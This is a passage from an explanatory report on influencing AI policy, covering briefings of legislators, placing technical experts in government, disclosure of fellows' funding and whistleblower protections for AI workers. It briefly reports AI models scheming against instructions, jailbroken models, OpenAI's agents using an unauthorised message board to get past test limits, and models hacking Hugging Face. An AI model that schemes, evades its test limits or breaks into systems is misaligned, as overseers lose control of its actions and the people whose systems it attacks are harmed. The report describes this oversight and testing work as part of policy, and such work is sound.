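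Reminder letters were an easy case because they are cheap and uncontroversial, and Brazilian mayors have the power to introduce them. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

Zelizer's experiments are closer to lobbying. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators in a southern US state. He prepared one-page sheets on 16 veterans' bills and briefed each of 76 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. He told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he spent about 15 minutes with each legislator covering all four. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. He estimated that it took about 20 conversations to gain a bill one more cosponsor.

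One of the bills contained a serious drafting error. Legislators he had briefed on it were 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, but the result suggests that the briefings informed legislators rather than just reminding them to be supportive.

He repeated the experiment in 2016 and pooled the results to see whether the effect spread between legislators who shared an office suite. Legislators cosponsored about 10% of bills when neither they nor an officemate had received a briefing. The table gives the increase over that figure:

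| Who received the briefing | Increase in cosponsorship |
|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 points |
| An officemate only | 3.5 points |
| Both | 11.8 points |

*When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports that an officemate's briefing had nearly 80% of the effect of a direct one, although Zelizer put the figure at about 60% when he spoke to Grossmann. Briefed legislators began to add their names to bills within a few weeks, but their officemates did so only towards the end of the 14-week session, and almost entirely on bills that reached the floor. An advocate with limited time might therefore brief two people who work closely together, several weeks before a vote.

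The evidence that a briefing also influences the legislator's officemates is weaker than the table makes it look. The appendix, Zelizer (2018), *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, includes an estimate for the first experiment alone, in which an officemate's briefing had no effect, so the spread comes from the second. It also compares insiders with outside lobbyists. In 2016 an advocate from a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings, which raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points, against 4.4 for briefings by the caucus's own staffer. Both figures have wide margins of error and the gap could be chance, but it is what one would expect if legislators trust a colleague's staff more. All 76 legislators whom Zelizer approached in 2015 agreed to a meeting, which few campaigners could hope for.

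Veterans' bills also faced unusually little opposition, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group. By contrast, García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon combined in 2024, though these lobbyists work on much besides AI. Even popular bills can fail for other reasons. The scholarship bill in Zelizer's sample sheet, which would have helped students training as military officers, probably failed because it would have cost the state at least $200,000 a year.

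Legislators also respond to evidence of what their own voters think. In New Mexico in 2008, half the legislators, chosen at random, received survey results from their districts on the governor's spending proposals. They were much more likely than the other half to vote with local opinion. At its meetings, ControlAI presents a poll in which 79% of British people supported an AI regulator. Results broken down by constituency might be more persuasive.

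### Showing a model at work

Many politicians have seen AI only at its least impressive. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip makes the point better than any polished talk. She also recommends a video, under two minutes long, in which the testing group Apollo Research presents experiments on models that schemed against their instructions.

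In April 2026, some US House members attended a closed briefing on jailbroken models, which are models manipulated to get round their built-in safety limits. The following week, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee on their advanced cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative Andrew Garbarino said such meetings help make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

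A demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, even to a sceptical listener who might never accept the claim from a written note. But it is poor evidence of how often the model does it. The presenter has chosen the example, may have needed thirty attempts to find it, and may be using a version that the company has since fixed. A careful briefer gives these details without being asked, and hides any instructions that would be dangerous to repeat. The audience should also remember that a company's demonstration of its own model can be both a warning and an advertisement.

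Vivid examples can also draw attention away from other risks. Members who watch a model break into a computer will probably leave thinking about hacking, even if the presenter is more worried about AI systems that resist correction. A live demonstration may fail in front of people who already doubted the model could do much, so it is wise to bring a recording.

None of the experiments above compared a demonstration with a written note. ControlAI could do this fairly easily by showing a demonstration to a random half of the parliamentarians it meets and comparing how many in each half later sign or ask a question. With 140 meetings and about a third signing, the test would reliably detect only a difference of around 20 percentage points, but enthusiasts for demonstrations might expect one that large.

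## Placing experts in government and supporting them there

An expert who works in an official's office is still there when the official writes the clause or the questionnaire, after a twenty-minute briefing would have ended. Zelizer's experiments also gave weak evidence that legislators listen more to a colleague's staffer than to a visiting advocate. Governments have several ways to bring in technical experts, and who pays for them matters a good deal.

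### Fellowships, loans, direct hires and advisers

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, pays people with technical or other expertise to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks. Fellows receive $113,000 a year, or $75,000 if they are junior, plus help with health care and moving costs, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. They need no policy experience. Horizon gives them ten weeks of part-time training, a mentor and a network of people in similar jobs, according to a notice from Rutgers University. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the Department of War and a national commission on biotechnology among recent hosts. TechCongress, another non-profit, places technologists only in Congress, usually for about a year.

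Experts can also join government on secondment. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state governments and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, joined the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, on these terms in April 2024. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalls that Congress had never funded the institute, which relied on "couch change" from the department's budget. He thinks one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. He helped to launch an international network of such institutes and left in January 2025, just before the change of administration. He had considered staying, but he was using up his sabbatical and didn't know what would become of the institute. Having a secure job to return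 to made it easy for him to join and to leave.

The UK's AI Security Institute hires people directly. British law normally requires departments to fill posts through open competition, which is slow, while sought-after AI researchers expect to start about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, avoided this delay by approving whole classes of post in advance. As conditions of the approval, candidates had to sit several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report regularly on its hires.

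Advisory posts are the least formal. Some are full-time government jobs, and others are unpaid and take a day or two a month.

| Route | Who pays | How long | What the person works on | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon, from donations | One or two years | Whatever the fellow and host agree | Horizon helps with the next job |
| Secondment under the 1970 Act | The lender, the agency or both | Up to two years, with a possible extension of two more | The agency's own work | Return to the lender |
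| Direct hire at the UK institute | The government | Often 24 months | Testing, research or policy | Another government post, or an outside job subject to official rules |
| Advisory post | The government, or nobody | As long as the minister wants | Advice, and sometimes dealings with companies | Whatever the adviser can find |

### The taskforce that began with one researcher

In June 2023, the tech investor Ian Hogarth took charge of a new British AI taskforce. The science department that housed it had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth started, the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, up from Rajkumar's three, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

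Total years of experience overstates the taskforce's expertise, because it counts people who had only partly joined. Yarin Gal became research director but kept his post at Oxford, and the two founders of a non-profit came on secondment. The taskforce also relied on outside groups, including the one that later became METR. Still, borrowing people was probably the only way to have a working team before the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November.

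The prime minister's interest helped too. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in 2023 at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak how fast the technology was moving. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the science secretary. Sunak also let Ollie Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, leave to become the taskforce's director. Ilott already knew how government worked, while Hogarth admitted in the report that he was still learning to speak "civil service".

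Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, so the sale cost him a great deal. Requiring people to sell their shares will deter some of them, and those who know the companies best are the most likely to own shares in them.

### Clifford between the companies and ministers

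At the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. The institute needed early access to companies' models, and no law required the companies to provide it. Governments had established ways of talking to each other, but Matt Clifford told TIME in 2024 that "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic".

Clifford had co-founded an investment firm and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. In spring 2023 he helped design the taskforce, and he later became vice-chair of its advisory board. In August the government asked him and Jonathan Black, of Oxford's school of government, to prepare the summit, as UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023) reported. Clifford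 led the negotiations at the summit. The declaration had 29 signatories, and nine companies agreed to let government institutes test models before release.

Clifford was roughly a broker in the sense used earlier. The companies might have agreed without him, since Sunak had met three of the chief executives himself. But a prime minister can't spend weeks settling what access means, and few civil servants knew the people they would have needed to call.

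Clifford kept the role when the government changed. He wrote the new Labour government's plan for AI and economic growth, and in 2025 he became Keir Starmer's adviser on carrying it out, with duties that included dealing with leading AI companies, according to Government Technology's *Matt Clifford appointed AI Opportunities Adviser*. The post was unpaid, and he left after six months for personal reasons, according to AInauten's *Architect of British government’s AI strategy joins Anthropic*.

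In September 2026 ARIA's chair joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported. He planned to keep chairing ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him leave the room.

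The science minister's reply, McDonald (2026), shows that officials had known about the job since 31 July. In August they had agreed that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. He resigned on 6 September, four days after the news became public, and stayed until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During those weeks ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald did not directly answer Onwurah's question about where the limit is.

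These measures could keep Clifford out of a funding decision and forbid him to pass on secrets, but he would still know how ministers think, and officials could still take his calls. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complains that British start-ups will now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. Clifford explained his move by saying that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic takes this seriously. He may well help Anthropic understand governments better. But he can no longer be a neutral broker, and companies and officials may be warier of the next person in that role.

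Anthropic had also hired Liam Booth-Smith, formerly Sunak's chief of staff, for its external affairs team. According to *Advice letter Liam Booth-Smith, External Affairs, Anthropic PBC*, the Cabinet Office did not think he had particularly sensitive information that would give the company an unfair advantage. But the letter described a risk from the contacts he had made in office.

### The institute in 2026

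By mid-2026 the institute had about 200 staff, roughly half of them technical. The AI Security Institute's job advert, *Director AISI*, describes two equal leaders, a chief research officer for the science and a director for policy, operations and national security. This structure makes permanent the early pairing of Hogarth's technical recruits with Ilott's knowledge of Whitehall.

It had good access to models in the spring. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, and it published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. Around the same time, its testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how they did it.

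British testers had more trouble getting access to new models in the autumn. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing them, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

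The interruption lasted only 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can't count on early access any more. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, such as setting requirements for British firms that test AI systems. They also warn against spreading its technical staff across too many tasks. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models, although a British law might not help much if the US government told American companies to refuse.

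The institute's standing with its own government, by contrast, was high. The October budget added £120 million to its funding, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the new prime minister about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

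Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day. One gave the institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute remained "highly uncertain". He said humans must stay in control of AI, and he set out four principles for an international agreement. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

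The letter probably didn't change Burnham's mind overnight. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credits the institute but also his talks with AI companies and other leaders, and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20. A suspected AI-assisted attack on the work and pensions ministry had just given him another reason. The institute clearly supplied wording, including a hedge, that he was willing to read out in public.

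The channel had also outlasted several of the people in it. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she then moved to part-time roles for personal reasons. Britain had also changed its prime minister twice since Sunak. The American testing centre lost much of its role in the same year, so a permanent institute doesn't guarantee that the channel will last, but it is more durable than one adviser's personal access to a minister.

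### What people in post need

In her letter about Clifford, Onwurah also asked what the Hugging Face incident meant for British policy. She wanted to know whether the reporting requirements were adequate and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. She asked for answers by 18 September, which gave officials ten working days.

A machine-learning researcher six months into a government job may need to understand a recent incident, such as OpenAI's agents using an unauthorised message board to get past their test limits. She needs a summary that is days old rather than months old, and an expert who can explain the incident by phone the same afternoon. Ideally this expert has no stake in the answer, which rules out many of the people who know most. A university or non-profit could keep a short list of such experts that includes their funding and past employers.

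A minister may decide that voluntary commitments are not enough and ask for options by the next morning. Whittlestone recommends preparing policy blueprints in quiet periods, and a researcher in government can use them here if they include a draft clause and the objections to it. Another department has to agree to the reply, which goes faster if she already knows someone there. She can't do any of this if her manager has filled her time with other urgent work.

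There is little direct evidence on which kinds of support matter most. The study of American city letters suggests that managers' attention and keeping the responsible staff may matter more than further research summaries. Hogarth's account of the taskforce's early months also supports this, since he credited Ilott's skill at building teams as well as the researchers. But Hogarth was praising his own organisation, and the taskforce was unusual in having the prime minister's backing.

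Fellowship schemes mostly report retention, which can't show on its own whether a fellow improved a bill. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, says that every fellow who completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. The figure excludes anyone who dropped out, and it might count policy jobs at AI companies. Applicants are also likely to want such careers anyway. Horizon could compare its fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place, and ask hosts a year later what they would have done differently without the fellow.

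A simple calculation suggests that a fellowship provides more useful time for the money if it lasts longer or if the next job is arranged early. If a fellow spends the first two months learning the job and the last two looking for another, and Horizon pays its health and training allowances every year, a one-year fellowship costs about $134,000 for eight useful months, or $16,750 a month. A two-year one costs about $265,000 for twenty, or $13,250 a month. If somebody lines up the next job in advance, the one-year fellowship has ten useful months at $13,400 each, nearly matching the two-year one. The four months are a guess, but the comparison holds as long as job-hunting takes a noticeable part of the year.

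Officials' job prospects also affect what they are willing to write. An official whose most likely next employer is an AI company has a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody mentions a job. The institute pays most staff up to £145,000, and some turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, so companies can always outbid it. But it can offer better career prospects in government. Ilott later became the science department's interim director general for AI, and the permanent post paid up to £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertised its top research job at £230,000 to £240,000.

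Charities can support people between jobs. Horizon's newer accelerator offers money and contacts to professionals who need three to twelve months to move into AI policy, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). A similar program for people leaving government would let them turn down a company's first offer.

### The dispute over who pays the fellows

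This kind of help depends on donors, whose role became controversial after Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023 (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now. They also pointed to the funder's ties with those companies, such as the $30 million it committed to OpenAI in 2017.

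The fellows were well placed. Three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to a passage of the article quoted by The New American. A fourth senator, planning a licensing regime for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the funder was "covertly" wielding influence.

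Horizon replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Its critics counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. He argued that government can't leave oversight of important technologies to companies and that it lacked independent expertise.

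"Covertly" was an exaggeration. Open Philanthropy listed the 15 members of its first class of technology fellows and their placements on its website, and Politico found the former OpenAI employee's history in his biography on Horizon's website. But a lobbyist or a rival senator's aide who received a memo from that fellow would have had no reason to look there, so publishing the information didn't ensure that they saw it.

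The charge about steering Congress is harder to answer. Even if Horizon gives fellows no instructions, its donors' priorities can have an effect, because people who already worry about catastrophic risks are more likely to hear of the fellowship and apply. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion among people sympathetic to the funder, raised a different problem, citing a campaigner's claim that funders avoided paying for public campaigns to pause AI for fear of losing influence.

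The claim that the fellows' work would benefit the leading companies looks weaker now than in 2023, since OpenAI and Google later opposed SB 1047. But it still has some basis, because a licensing system could benefit those companies.

Better disclosure would deal with most of the secrecy. The Civil Service Commission already publishes a list every six months of people whom departments have hired under its class approvals. The edition from Civil Service Commission (2025) gives the name, post, type of exception and length of term for the institute's head of testing, among others. Secondments count as exceptions even when the person won an open competition. A similar register for outside-funded staff in Congress and federal agencies could require:

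- the person's name, host office, dates and subjects of work
- who pays them, and the main donors behind that organisation
- their employer before the post, and for two years after it
- any decisions they must stay out of because a funder or former employer has money at stake

A US equivalent of the British list would have to cover junior staff, whom the British one largely omits, because a junior fellow may be the only person in a senator's office who understands the subject. Fellows should also mention their funding when they first deal with another office. This would take Horizon little extra work, since it already publishes much of the information. Some fellows in national security posts would need an exemption, which the British list also allows.

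The same rules should apply to people who want looser regulation. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (April 2026) reported that the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, had not disclosed its board, and that one member was a major donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia. A register limited to government posts would miss a case like this, so think tanks that brief legislators would need to name their boards and large donors as well.

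Even with complete disclosure, one philanthropist's money would still fund a large share of the AI specialists in Congress. More donors with different views and public money would both help. At Horizon's rates, Congress could fund a hundred technical fellows of its own for about $13 million a year, and no outside funder would choose them.

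## What the law protects

Experts in government offices and AI companies sometimes learn of a danger that their employer would rather not disclose. Whether they can safely report it depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell. A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Most whistleblower laws protect reports to a manager or a public authority, but few protect reports to journalists or campaign groups. This section is not legal advice, because small differences in the facts can change the outcome.

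### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement clause*, a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The clause had no end date. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, the clause would have covered even criticism based only on public facts.

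Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the clauses and said it would leave them out of future contracts.

A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks the employees feared were still legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raised risks, to create an anonymous way to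 report concerns to the board and regulators, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

Lawmakers have since dealt with parts of this. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and members of Congress from both parties introduced a federal bill. But both concern reports to managers and authorities, so neither would have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, also point out that OpenAI's promise left other AI companies free to propose similar contracts.

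### California's two laws

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so its laws cover many of the people who build the models. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. It covers reports to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. Under a 2023 amendment, punishing an employee within 90 days of a report is presumed to be retaliation, though the employer can rebut that presumption.

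Section 1102.5 does not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53, which Scott Wiener sponsored, partly filled this gap from 1 January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk"
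- a violation of SB 53 itself

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter.

The protection is narrow in two ways. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An early draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI considered close to ideal, but late amendments narrowed eligibility (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Second, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by one of a few listed routes.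 The risk from a model that was very good at explaining how to make ordinary explosives might not qualify, however many people the model endangered.

SB 53 also made the older law, section 1102.5, more useful. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework or kept quiet about an incident had often broken no law. Now a large developer can violate state law by doing either, or by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 therefore protects any employee who reports this conduct, including an engineer with no safety role.

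For example, in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee who noticed the same omission could have reported it to the attorney general as a suspected violation, whereas two years earlier it would probably have broken only the company's own promise.

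OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The governor had until 30 September to sign the year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The provisions above are those he signed in 2025, so anyone relying on them should check for later amendments.

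Neither law protects an employee who takes confidential information to an outside safety group. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for alledgedly doing so. The company called it a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Koch runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers.

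Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects this kind of disclosure and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on the firings because he didn't know what the researchers had shared. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Someone in that job has to talk to outsiders and could be fired over a disagreement about how much they were allowed to say. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their request has no legal force.

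Signing an open letter usually reveals nothing confidential. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may protect people who sign a letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*.

### The European directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states must write into their national laws, protects a much wider group. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and the staff of suppliers. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

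Someone who suspects a breach can report it within the company or go straight to an authority. If the employer then punishes them, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The authority has to acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give substantive feedback within three months. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends similar deadlines for American law, because people who expect no response tend not to report.

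The directive also protects some people who go public. They qualify if they reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it in any official EU language and remain anonymous while answering the office's questions. Workers in San Francisco can presumably use it too, but the EU's whistleblower directive probably wouldn't stop a Californian employer from dismissing them for doing so.

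Like section 1102.5, the directive protects reports of legal breaches, but not reports of dangers that break no law. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A reckless plan that is lawful in California may therefore be illegal in the EU.

### The bill in Congress

No general federal statute protects private-sector workers who report a danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect those at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with co-sponsors from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

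In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement doesn't list which amendments survived. Even if this one did, the defence bill still needs final votes and the president's signature. If the amendment was dropped, the whistleblower bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it separately. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a broader draft, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

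Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone in the company with authority to act. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back, with double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights.

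Bullock and Arnold think the bill does almost everything such a law should, though they note that it would probably not protect someone who reports a highly speculative future harm or goes to the media. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) also support the bill but want many changes. They wrote their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, for Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), and the think tank CARMA. Several of the gaps they identify follow from the bill's plain wording, although AIWI could be expected to want more protection because it exists to help whistleblowers.

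The phrase about failing to respond appropriately is a problem because an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The law for federal employees requires proof only of the danger. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any precaution it had taken. The bill also protects reports of violations of federal law but not state law, although most of the detailed American rules on AI are in state laws such as SB 53.

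Another gap affects people who test a company's models without working for it. Many belong to independent testing organisations, and Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect them against the AI company whose conduct they report. The proposed fix is to cover anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

The remedies may also be too small. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Courts disagree about whether lost equity counts as back pay. Employees on work visas may also have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and the bill doesn't mention immigration status.

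Finally, the bill would make a silencing contract unenforceable but would not punish a company for writing one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 government report that found sweeping agreements discourage employees from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can fine a company just for imposing such an agreement, and one case ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would have addressed OpenAI's exit agreements more directly than anything now in the bill, at least where they discouraged reports to the government.

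### Officials and classified information

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most employees of US executive agencies if they reasonably believe that they are revealing a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The AI bill would extend the danger standard to company employees.

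Federal employees can even report wrongdoing to a journalist, as long as the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some overnight flights. The government fired him in 2006. Nine years later, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because only an agency regulation, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure.

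The Act leaves out many of the people who shape AI policy. It excludes posts that the government has exempted from normal hiring rules because they involve making policy, which covers most political appointees. Career officials could also lose the Act's protection if the Trump administration moves them into Schedule Policy/Career, its new category for posts that influence policy. The Act doesn't cover congressional staff, so a Horizon fellow in a senator's office has much less protection than one in a federal agency.

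The Act may also fail to protect officials who report wrongdoing by the AI companies they examine. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that it did not protect a tax official who reported a private company's suspected wrongdoing, in which the government had no part. By that reasoning, a tester at the Commerce Department who reports that a company faked its results might not be covered. She probably would be covered if she reported that her managers knew and hid the finding. A separate statute protects employees of federal contractors, and it may help some AI company staff who work on government contracts.

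Staff of the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies have their own rules. They can take an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law forbids reprisals, including the removal of a security clearance, but employees mostly must seek a remedy within the executive branch rather than in court.

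These routes do not include disclosure to the public. Anyone who gives classified information to an unauthorised person may be committing a crime, even if they wanted to reveal a serious danger. This restriction will affect more AI work if the NSA leads classified testing of models, as the draft of the June order proposed. An NSA analyst who thought managers had ignored an alarming result could go to the inspector general or the committees, but could not ask an outside AI researcher for a second opinion.

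In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in companies and most of government. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, or an attempt to conceal one of these. The danger does not have to be catastrophic or illegal, and a contract cannot remove the protection.

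Telling the employer is easiest, and the conditions become stricter as the information goes further. A worker who goes to a regulator must choose one from an official list and reasonably believe that the matter is within its responsibilities and that the allegation is substantially true. Choosing a regulator could be confusing for AI concerns, because Britain has no single AI regulator. A worker who goes to the press must usually also have a good reason for not using the other routes, not be doing it for money, and have acted reasonably overall.

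The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act, and it excludes the staff of the intelligence services. It covers researchers at the AI Security Institute, who are civil servants, but some of their work concerns national security. They can also complain to the Civil Service Commission if someone asks them to break the Civil Service Code.
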